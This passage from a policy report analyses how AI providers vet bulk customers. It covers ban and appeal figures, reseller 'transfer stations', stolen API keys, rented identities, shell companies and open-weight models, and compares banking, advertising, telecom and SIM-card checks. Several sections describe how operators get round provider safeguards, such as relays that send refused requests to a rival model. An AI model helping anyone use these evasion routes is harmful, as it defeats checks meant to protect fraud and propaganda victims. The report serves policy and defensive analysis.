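Canada's response to the shooting is part of Bill C-34, which Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) summarises. Operators of large chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis and disclose each report of harmful content or behaviour and how they responded. The maximum fine would be 5 percent of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The bill's list of harmful content includes incitement to violence and terrorism but not fraud or influence operations. Its list of harmful behaviour includes a chatbot posing as a human being, as the dating-app personas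 did, but the duty would probably fall on the studio that ran the apps, not on Anthropic, which supplied the model. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year.

Two American states have created reporting duties for AI developers. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records a law, signed in March, that creates an office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting. Enterprise DNA (2026) describes an Illinois law that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident that could cause harm, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent, and requires an annual independent audit. Probably neither law would apply to LKM, because the model did what the customer asked and a regulator might not regard that as an incident.

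### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The 2026 figure is about 63,000 bans a day, so software must be making most of the decisions.

Appeals rose at about the same rate as bans, from 52,000 to 398,000. Successful appeals rose much faster, from 1,700 to 42,000, so the share that succeeded went from about 3 percent to nearly 11 percent. Anthropic (2025) had reported about 4 percent for the second half of 2024. The published totals are consistent either with its software banning more innocent people or with its reviewers becoming more willing to admit mistakes.

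These figures also leave the error rate very uncertain. If the only wrongly banned accounts were the 42,000 that Anthropic restored, the error rate was about 0.4 percent. But fewer than 4 percent of banned accounts appealed. If the rest were wrongly banned as often as those that appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since spammers with hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal. But some honest users also give up, and reviewers can reject valid appeals.

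None of these figures distinguishes a student with a chat account from a company that orders articles through the API, or an influence operation from a person who signed up in an unsupported country. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report would not be noticeable in a total of 11.4 million.

Customers must log in to their banned account to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The company promises to reply as soon as it can, whereas Google has promised cloud customers an answer within two business days. Individual subscribers can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy. A small translation company might care more about a deadline for the reply, because it has to decide whether to wait or rebuild its software around another model.

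No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, wants everyone who appeals to get a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. It points out that a public complaint can sometimes make a company reconsider. That helps people with a large following, which most small businesses don't have.

### Whether to tell customers why

Banks keep their reports secret because a suspect who learns of one can move the money. An AI provider cannot keep a ban secret, since the customer will notice losing access. If the provider wants the police to watch a scam in progress, it may have to leave the account open, and the scammers will keep using it. In a case like "Date Bait", even a few weeks of secrecy could cost the victims a lot of money. The provider would then do better to call the police at once, as banks must in urgent cases, and then close the account.

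Telling customers why they were banned can help honest ones contest the decision. Suppose a translation agency loses its account after producing fifty similar restaurant reviews. If it knows that the reviews were the problem, it can send the originals and the client's order. Without a reason, it can only insist that it is honest, which a dishonest customer would also do. Having to give reasons would also discourage a provider from banning people based on a risk score that its own staff cannot explain.

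Giving suspended customers a reason offers honest ones a chance to correct a mistake, which is worth some risk. The usual objection is that reasons also teach abusers how to avoid detection. The Bangladeshi operator, for instance, could easily have changed the script's batch sizes. But Anthropic has since published those sizes, the name of the program and the number of accounts, evidently because it thought warning other companies was worth the risk of informing the operator.

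A provider could tell the customer which rule it applied and which content broke that rule, but withhold the signals that linked the accounts. The agency would learn about the restaurant reviews but not that its payment card had matched a card on another account. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision could check the withheld evidence. Unless the reviewer asked about the card, the agency could not explain that the two accounts shared it only because they had the same accountant, so some errors would get through.

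### A standard enforcement report

Banks' reports are secret, but they follow one form and go to one agency. Each AI company decides what to publish and how to count it. OpenAI presents its threat reports as case studies, while Anthropic publishes both case studies and totals. Both companies use the Breakout Scale, so a common format for enforcement figures should be possible.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, uses prescribed templates to cover content moderation, enforcement and complaints. But it applies only to certain features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and most bulk customers would use the API.

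A report on bulk customers could start with the following figures, most of which are missing from Anthropic's transparency page:

| Figure to publish every six months | On Anthropic's page for January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers flagged, reviewed by a person and cleared | No figure |
| Warnings, lower limits and suspensions | No figure |
| Bans, by reason and type of customer | 11.4 million accounts, no breakdown |
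| Time from first alert to ban | No figure |
| Appeals and results, by reason for the ban | 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, no breakdown |
| Tips received, and referrals to companies and authorities | 15,079 child-safety reports only |
| Outside audit of a sample of decisions | No result |

The report should count customers as well as accounts. Otherwise, banning the operator in Bangladesh looks like 29 successes and banning LKM like one. It should also give the date of the first alert. Without that date, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company was investigating LKM in the weeks before the ban or had not yet noticed it.

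An auditor could measure wrongful bans fairly cheaply by taking a random sample of banned customers and judging each case without seeing the provider's conclusion. If 20 of 400 sampled bans were wrong, the error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take two percentage points. The auditor would need access to private prompts, and customers with zero data retention would have left little to examine.

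Missed abusers are much harder to count. In the earlier example of 10,000 bulk customers, the software failed to flag two of the 20 abusive ones. If an auditor read the work of 400 randomly chosen unflagged customers, the sample would have only about an 8 percent chance of including either of them, and the auditor would be reading the work of businesses that nobody suspected. A less intrusive method is to count how many of the abusers exposed by outside tips had already set off an internal alert. Anthropic first identified the radio operation through such a tip, which suggests that its own systems had missed it.

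## How customers get around vetting

An auditor who samples a provider's customers can miss anyone who uses somebody else's account. Some people buy access from an unauthorised reseller. Others use a stolen API key, a rented identity or a company that hides its real owner. A customer can also switch to another provider, or download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can see it.

The best figures on these routes concern AI companies that copied Claude by harvesting its answers. They show how many false accounts a determined organisation can assemble, but nobody has published a count of the propagandists or fraudsters who do the same.

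### The resale market

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese developers can buy it easily. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers that run overseas servers, which developers call transfer stations. The server forwards a customer's requests to Anthropic as if they were the reseller's own and sends back the answers. Other businesses supply the accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, and most do only one or two of these jobs. When Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, its suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

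The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of one Beijing office building who says six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The servers were on 457 networks, none with more than about 11 percent of them, so no single hosting company could shut the market down. Cryptocurrency helps with the payments, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026).

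Most of the buyers Qian describes are programmers, students, academics and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to regional restrictions and to prices that individual researchers cannot afford. The traffic Team Cymru measured doesn't look much like bulk writing either. Seventeen of the relays uploaded about 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they downloaded, whereas LKM, on the earlier estimate, sent only about one and a half tokens for each token it received. The imbalance might come from model copying, or from programming tools that submit whole files and get short answers, but Team Cymru could not see the contents.

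Resold access typically costs 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic charges. Resellers exploit free credit and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, and some pay with stolen cards. Resellers may also cheat their customers. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, while the real Gemini 2.5 scored almost 84 percent. Some Chinese developers told her that the profit comes from selling records of what customers type.

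At those prices, LKM's $201 order would have cost between $20 and $60, so evading the checks can be cheaper than complying with them. But the saving is small for an agency that also has to pay for 70 websites, and the reseller would keep a copy of every prompt. A programmer risks leaking some code, while a propagandist would be giving a stranger material for blackmail, which some developers already warn about.

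### Thousands of quiet accounts

Anthropic reports how many accounts several Chinese companies used to reach Claude through resellers. The last column is a simple average, and individual accounts would have varied.

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Almost 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
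| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A casual Claude user could send six requests a day, so a volume limit on each account would have missed Moonshot entirely, although Anthropic could see that most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If LKM had spread its work over as many accounts, it would have generated fewer than two articles per account.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. The US government describes activity on a similar scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI* quotes a White House memo on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". MeriTalk reports a warning from three federal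 agencies that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

Few propagandists could build a pool of accounts like Alibaba's, but they could rent part of one. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the dating-app studio bought its access through Chinese resellers too. If a provider bans a shared pool over one customer's behaviour, the other customers lose access as well. Anthropic says it tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

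### Stolen keys

An API key is a password that a customer's software sends with each request. Companies sometimes leave their keys in public code or in apps that anyone can download, and thieves search for them. When a thief uses a stolen key, the requests appear to come from a customer the provider has already checked, so it has no particular reason to distrust them. The provider also bills the customer for the thief's requests.

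In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on several stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' activity. Neither case involved bulk content, but three weeks would be ample time to generate it, since by the earlier estimate LKM could have taken 39 minutes to generate everything it published.

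Microsoft sued a group of resellers in December 2024, alleging that they had collected exposed customer keys to its Azure OpenAI service and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden material such as sexual images of celebrities. By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had publicly named four of the people it accused, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit shows that resellers can leave enough evidence to identify them, at least when a large company is willing to pay for the investigation.

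Key theft also complicates enforcement. If a provider bans the account that sent the fake news, it may punish the victim, whose own product stops working. It would do better to cancel the key first and investigate afterwards. A spending alert could help the owner notice the theft, but a thief who wants $10 worth of articles from a company that spends $50,000 a month would not set one off.

Some resellers buy stolen credentials. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap Claude access, answered its customers' requests with a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

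### Rented faces and hidden owners

A check that compares a passport with a live selfie should stop someone who has only a stolen document, but Qian reports two ways around it. Some people use AI to forge the document or the face. Others recruit real people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass the check for them, and those recruits may later have to explain what someone else did in their names. Her evidence for this recruitment comes from informal conversations and desk research.

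The closest thing to a market price for a rented identity comes from a different kind of check. Worldcoin verifies people by their eyes, and traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each to people who wanted accounts with it. If a rented identity cost $30, the Bangladeshi operator would have needed $840 for the 28 accounts beyond the first. That is not much for a government, but it is several times what LKM's 8,913 full-length articles would have cost to generate.

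A company can hide its identity from vetting by using a shell company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax used one to run a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The shell had no obvious connection to MiniMax and did not disclose one. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges for training, which would explain why MiniMax sold only its rivals' models.

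A name and registration number would show that a shell company exists, but to find its parent, a provider would have to ask about owners, check the answer and ask again later. A check on the day an account opens cannot detect later changes in ownership or risk. Liang (2026) makes this point about timing in *Business identity checks face limits as A7 case, UK prosecutions expose changing*, using a sanctions-evasion case and British prosecutions over directors' identities.

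### Who is behind the reseller

One account that Anthropic examined was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Verifying the account holder's passport would have shown Anthropic who ran the relay, but nothing about the customer writing the application.

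Mixing customers' requests also obscures the patterns that monitoring relies on. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that the mixture of accounts and cloud platforms can make malicious activity hard to detect. A retailer's catalogue, a student's homework and fifty fake posts about electricity prices might all pass through the same account. The fifty posts might also be split across ten accounts.

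Banning a relay may not stop its customers. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relays behind the platform for life-science researchers, but the operator returned within days. A few weeks later, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Banks have a similar problem with customers they never meet. A small Kenyan bank with no branch in the United States might keep an account at an American bank, its correspondent, which makes dollar payments for the Kenyan bank's customers. The American bank examines the Kenyan bank's business, supervision and controls, and mostly relies on the Kenyan bank to check its own customers. This is reasonable because the Kenyan bank, unlike a transfer station, has a licence to lose and a regulator that inspects it.

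FATF is stricter about payable-through accounts, which let the foreign bank's customers use the correspondent account directly. The bank providing the account must satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. FATF also forbids dealings with shell banks, which have no real presence in the country that licensed them and no supervised parent group. Reselling a model is closest to a payable-through account, because the reseller's customers write the prompts themselves.

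A duty to vet resellers' customers on that model would need several parts:

- The reseller would tell the provider that it resells, identify each customer and ask anyone who orders in bulk what the content is for.
- It would attach a code to every request, always the same one for the same customer. The provider could then follow a customer's orders without knowing the name.
- It would keep identity records for a fixed period and disclose a name when the provider had evidence of abuse.
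- Any smaller reseller that bought from it would have to accept the same terms.
- An auditor would test the checks, for instance by trying to open an account with false details.

Giving each of a reseller's customers a code matters most for bulk content. The codes would separate one customer's fifty posts from other customers' catalogue and homework, and the reseller could still keep its client list from a provider that might want to sell to those clients directly. But a dishonest reseller could give one customer ten codes, so the auditor would also need to compare codes with payments.

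An app that passes on any request its users make has much the same risks as a reseller, but one that only corrects spelling probably shouldn't have to go through every vetting check. The proposed US rule for cloud companies included a similar duty for foreign resellers of rented servers.

Transfer stations would ignore a duty to declare resale, but the duty would still let the provider suspend an account for undeclared resale without proving that anyone's content was deceptive. Similarly, Anthropic can already demand identification when it detects signs of resale, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it.

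### Moving to another model

Customers can get around strict safeguards by switching to a model they think has weaker ones. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the model's protections spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The platform for life-science researchers automated the same choice with software that sent a competitor the requests Claude would refuse. A provider with strict checks may therefore drive its worst customers to the least careful company, which is a good argument for applying the same rules to all providers.

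Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because there is no account to check. Generating text with them is also cheap. If a rented graphics chip costs $3 an hour and can generate 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous requests, LKM's 15.45 million output tokens would take about 4.3 hours and cost about $13. Someone would have to set up the software, but LKM already had staff who could run 70 websites and publish to them automatically.

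The clearest documented influence operation of this kind is the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. One of the ChatGPT user's monthly reports said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two models anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm that, and even if the teams did experiment with these models, it is unclear how much of the published material the models wrote.

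The wider programme had little success on foreign platforms. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western sites, but fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments. None of the Takaichi campaign videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. These small audiences are weak evidence about the quality of open-weight models, since most campaigns written with ChatGPT and Claude also had small audiences.

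Other public cases are less direct. OpenAI had earlier reported users in China who wanted open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing e-mails. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work on Claude, but the finished system runs on local models and kept operating.

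This short list may badly understate the problem, because providers' reports don't include operations that never use a hosted model. OpenAI learned about the Chinese models only because the user came back to ChatGPT to polish reports.

Customers' return to hosted models for routine office work suggests that these models are still more convenient than downloadable ones. Programmers have a stronger reason to stay. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers in China preferred Claude for writing code, even though they could download capable Chinese models for free. BBS and the dating-app studio used Claude to build software, so they would probably have lost more by switching than the Kenyan marketer, who needed fifty short posts.

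### Displacement, or a higher price

Qian argues that each new control has produced a business for evading it. Location blocks created a market for VPNs, and phone checks created one for foreign phone numbers. If that pattern holds for bulk content, vetting would inconvenience honest customers while propagandists carried on elsewhere, possibly where nobody could watch them. That loss of visibility is the most serious part of the argument. While LKM used one account under one organisation, Anthropic could read everything it ordered. If LKM had generated the same articles on a rented chip, investigators would have had only the websites to examine.

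But operators who move after a ban do not always return to full output. If providers ban 100 operations and 60 start again elsewhere at half their previous output, total output falls by 70 percent. A ban can also help expose operations that survive it. Anthropic traced the logins of the relay with a dozen customers to servers that a banned account farm had also used. Each time operators move, they may reuse a server, payment card or script that links them to a banned operation.

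Vetting probably hinders small operators and ordinary businesses more than states, since a police unit with hundreds of staff can run its own models. As far as Anthropic reports, LKM and BBS each used a single account and apparently did not use resellers. Checks would have forced them to spend time and take risks they had so far avoided. Some firms like them would try to get around the checks and others might decide the contract wasn't worth the effort, but we can't tell from the published cases how many would do each.

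Providers could also make evasion more expensive, without checking identity documents, by limiting free credit and subscriptions that cost less than the usage they allow. Much of the resellers' discount depends on these offers. The limits would have some drawbacks for honest customers who like free trials.

### Tests of displacement

A researcher with the full list of LKM's domains and the date of the ban, which Anthropic would have to disclose, could check whether the ban worked by counting the articles the sites published each week before and after it. If the sites stopped publishing, the ban worked for at least as long as they stayed inactive. If they continued at the same pace, LKM had found another model or gone back to human writers, and a change in the style of the articles might suggest which.

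Resale prices would show whether identity checks make evasion more expensive. Qian mentions public lists that rank transfer stations by current price and reliability. A researcher could compare resale prices for Claude before and after Anthropic introduced selfie checks in April 2026, and do the same for a provider that made no such change. A lasting rise in the resale price of Claude alone would support the case for vetting. If prices did not change, the checks were probably too rare or too easy to pass.

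Providers could run a better experiment. A provider could demand identification from a randomly chosen half of the accounts that show weak signs of resale. It would then track how many customers in each half left, came back under new names or turned up in another company's investigations. To count the last group, companies would have to match coded customer records, with a court or an independent body holding the key.

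None of these tests would reveal much about open-weight models. The best evidence about those would come from computers that police seize in raids on scam compounds, which should show what software the gangs were running. If most of the machines held downloaded models, vetting by providers would prevent less fraud than the cases from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

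## What vetting has achieved in other industries, and what it costs

Until somebody runs tests like these, the best evidence on vetting comes from industries that have done it for years. Banks have the longest record, but advertising has produced the clearest measurements.

### How much criminal money banks stop

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that the banking rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminals' finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a blog post about the paper, quotes the figures behind this. Criminals take in an estimated $3 trillion a year, the rules help the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. On those figures, businesses spend over $100 for every dollar the authorities intercept.

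Other estimates are only slightly higher. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite 0.2 percent from the United Nations and 1.1 percent from Europol, the EU's police agency. They also cite a survey that put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020.

Judge and Kashyap call this performance abysmal, but they explain why the share of money seized is a poor measure. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the percentages depend on guesses. A system that deterred most launderers would also leave little to seize, so it could look like a failure.

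Pol's comparison of costs with recoveries also gives the rules no credit for crimes they deterred. He answers that the rules' supporters have never measured deterrence, and he found that the system has had no specific targets for reducing crime since 1990. His criticism is fair, but the effect on crime remains unknown and could be much larger or smaller than the seizures suggest. AI providers risk overlooking deterrence too if they count only the accounts they ban.

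### What investigators do with banks' reports

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* examined what 19 large American banks reported in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, investigators followed up a median of 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held at all 19 banks, about 26,000 alerts led to a follow-up, or one in 625. The banks employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion.

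Risk ratings did not narrow the search much either. The banks considered about 2.36 million customers high-risk. They reported a median of roughly 6 percent of these customers, and investigators followed up on 0.3 percent. The institute lobbies for banks, which want to file fewer reports. A report can also be useful without anyone contacting the bank again. Even so, an AI provider should expect most customers who fit a risky profile to be harmless.

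Automatic reports get even less use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in the ten years to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent through the main government database. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. A law requiring AI providers to report every customer above a fixed volume could easily produce reports that mostly go unread, too.

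Defenders of the system point to the criminal cases that use bank reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, almost 89 percent of the American tax agency's criminal investigations had a report on the main suspect, according to IRS (2026). Over three years, cases that used the reports had a 98 percent conviction rate and produced nearly $500 million in restitution for victims. But only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a report. In the others, investigators presumably looked up someone they already suspected. Many suspects would have a report on file anyway, since institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports that year.

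Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, uses the same figures to argue for abolishing the system. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he assumes that the tax agency opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, because the real number was not yet public. Even on that assumption, his total of 275 is too low. It matches the number of investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, and including those that began with other kinds of report raises it to about 308. It also covers only one agency, while FinCEN lists 464 with access to its search tool. The FBI, for instance, arrested 5,957 people with links to bank reports in the same year, though nobody has published how many of those cases began with such a report.

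Anthony's better argument is that if investigators mostly use the reports after they have a suspect, they could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. The same argument would favour requiring AI providers to keep records for a limited time rather than report customers in advance. Keeping records would not have helped with LKM, the French advertising agency, since the police had no reason to suspect it until somebody had connected the 70 websites.

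In its earlier survey, which Judge and Kashyap describe, GAO asked more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. About 72 percent had used bank reports in existing investigations. On balance, the reports seem useful for reference but weak as warnings. Banks also needed 21.41 hours on average to complete a suspicious activity report, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to another Bank Policy Institute survey described by Consumer Finance Monitor.

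### What happened when Meta had to verify advertisers

Meta has measured the effects of requiring advertisers to prove who they are. Reuters obtained internal documents describing the unpublished results, and Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, republished the Reuters investigation.

Taiwan and Singapore require Meta to verify advertisers. In Meta's own tests, scam advertisements there fell immediately by as much as 29 percent, though the typical fall was presumably smaller.

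Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules cut investment scams in advertisements by 96 percent in a year and impersonation by 94 percent. But Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and a website where citizens could report them. According to Meta's staff, regulators also threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. The ministry's figures cover all these measures, so Meta's 29 percent is a better guide to what an identity check can do by itself.

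Meta also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. This doesn't show that verifying everyone would halve the problem, because scammers had good reason to avoid the check while it was optional, and some would find a way to pass once it became compulsory.

Much of the benefit to Taiwan came from shifting advertisements to other countries. Advertisers often buy space in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. Meta's staff concluded that the harm would move too unless the company enforced verification worldwide.

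This displacement was unusually easy because Meta's own software carried it out. A propagandist who loses access to Claude has to find another model and perhaps change some code. That takes more effort, though the speed of the resale market suggests it may not be much more.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could lose it up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, because it would turn unverified advertisers away. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach almost $7.9 billion, nearly four times the cost of the checks. A company that already worked with Google on verification quoted at least $20 per advertiser. The documents describe that price as too high for Meta, but Meta says it turned the company down because the company's process was too slow.

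Meta has since moved closer to general verification. In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. A Meta policy director said in November that half of its advertisers had been through verification (Haberler, *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor*, 2026). The two figures can both be true if the unverified half are mostly small advertisers.

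A target based on revenue would suit AI providers badly, because a provider could verify the customers behind 90 percent of its revenue without checking any as small as LKM. Size is also a doubtful sign of safety in advertising. A 2022 Meta analysis found that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, names advertiser verification as one possible remedy for scam advertisements. The Commission also faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post these advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. Meta can still contest the findings.

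Horwitz and Tham, two of the Reuters reporters, found that Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold a higher price. In the earlier example of 10,000 bulk customers, a provider would reach 95 percent accuracy only if it flagged no more than about one honest customer in 10,000. An AI provider could instead ask for identification at a lower threshold. This would inconvenience honest customers without cutting them off, and the provider would not earn extra income from suspected fraudsters.

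### Thresholds for calls, e-mail and online shops

Under rules the Federal Communications Commission adopted in December 2020, American phone companies must take effective steps to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, no matter how few calls those customers make. This includes knowing who the customers are. Many companies also attach a digital signature to each call, which they can use to attest that they know the caller and that the caller is allowed to use the number.

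Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Vetting may have contributed, but phone companies introduced the signatures and better call-blocking software in the same period, and regulators took several large robocall operations to court. Some scammers also switched to text messages.

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove that the messages come from the stated domain, offer one-click unsubscription from marketing messages, and keep the share of messages that recipients mark as spam below 0.3 percent. Yahoo adopted similar rules but did not publish a number for what counts as bulk.

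Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail in 2024, and reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a fall of 265 billion. This shows senders complied, but a fraudster can authenticate mail from a newly registered domain. Google's limit on spam complaints may be more useful, since it depends on how recipients react. AI providers have no equivalent, because readers of an article don't know which model wrote it.

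The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to check anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total within a year. The marketplace must collect and verify the seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and suspend sellers who do not cooperate. Sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue must also disclose their names and contact details to buyers. The law was a response to stolen and counterfeit goods, but its effect on them is hard to measure because nobody has a reliable count of how many were on sale before it.

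The next table applies the e-mail and marketplace thresholds to three known AI customers. Each generated item counts as one message or sale, and the customer's spending on the model replaces sales revenue.

| Customer | 5,000 items a day | 200 items and $5,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| LKM, 8,913 articles | Not at its average pace, which was at most about 116 a day | No; the articles would have cost about $201 |
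| The Bangladeshi operator, 3,300 items | No | No; the spending would be far too low |
| The dating-app studio, 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Yes, at almost 169,000 a day; not if it split them evenly among 100 organisations | Yes, within two weeks at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price or about eight months at Haiku 5.5's |

Neither rule would have caught the two propagandists. Both thresholds come from markets where harm increases with volume and where sending a message or selling a product leaves a record that is hard to divide. Generated text does not reliably meet either condition.

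### SIM cards

Well over a hundred countries require people to show identification to buy a prepaid SIM card, usually with the stated aim of fighting crime. Their experience gives little reason to expect identity checks to work by themselves. The GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, reported in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but governments have produced little evidence to contradict it.

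Mexico introduced a register of mobile phone users in 2009 and abolished it in 2012, after a review found that it had not helped prevent or prosecute the crimes it targeted. The Philippines passed a SIM card registration law in 2022. A year later, investigators told the country's Senate that they had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey.

SIM card registration may reduce crime even though there is little evidence that it does. Countries often introduce it when crime is already rising, and few have compared similar regions with and without it. But Mexico and the Philippines suggest how a superficial check on everyone can fail. Phone companies had to process millions of people quickly, so the checks were poor, and criminals could still use stolen phones or somebody else's name. An AI provider that asked every API customer for a document and never looked at the account again could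 expect a similar result.

### When the company can still stop the harm

A phone company carries the fraudulent call, a social network displays the advertisement and a bank moves the money, so each can interrupt the harm while it is happening. For example, victims and their banks reported over $362.6 million in stolen money to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program in the 2025 fiscal year. FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and returned $95.5 million of that to victims within the year.

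AI providers usually lose control much earlier than advertising platforms or banks do. Closing an account would not remove LKM's articles, and it would probably not disable the dashboards that the Turkish technology firm BBS had built. Vetting can only prevent the next article or piece of software, so success rates from advertising or banking probably overstate what it would achieve against propaganda.

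Live conversation is an exception. Claude generated the dating-app personas' replies while users were waiting for them, so closing the accounts would have immediately stopped about three-quarters of the profiles from replying, unless the studio had another model ready. Evidence from phone companies therefore applies fairly well to fraudulent chatbots and to voice cloning that scammers use during calls.

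Providers have one advantage over banks, which often see money only after someone has stolen it. A provider may see a scam's script before the first victim does. Vetting could use that advantage if someone read the script in time, but a passport check at sign-up happens too early to reveal it.

### Stored documents and lost anonymity

Identity checks also create records that thieves want. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers had attacked a company that handled Discord's customer support.

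Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform when they review an appeal. This protects customers if someone breaks into Anthropic's systems, but a breach at Persona could still expose images of their faces, which they can't replace as they could a stolen passport.

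Confidential reports can leak from governments too. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 confidential FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports. The leak served the public interest by revealing serious failures at five of the world's largest banks, but it also showed that the government could not guarantee the secrecy of reports about people who had not been charged with a crime. If AI providers filed such reports, the reports might contain customers' prompts as well as their names.

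Journalists and dissidents would face a different risk. Suppose a reporter in exile uses Claude to translate leaked documents from her home country. If Anthropic had only her e-mail address, it would have little to give a government that wanted to identify her. After an identity check, her passport is on file, and someone with access to both the passport and the translations could connect them. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and not to train models on it, but it will disclose the data where the law requires.

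Anthropic concedes that verification "can be a meaningful ask". It revised its policy in June 2026, and TechCrunch, as summarised by PYMNTS, linked the change to pressure on AI companies over fraud and underage users. TechCrunch also expected people to notice the change more if checks spread across the free and paid versions of Claude. For bulk customers, it matters more whether the checks will spread to the API.

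### People and firms without accepted papers

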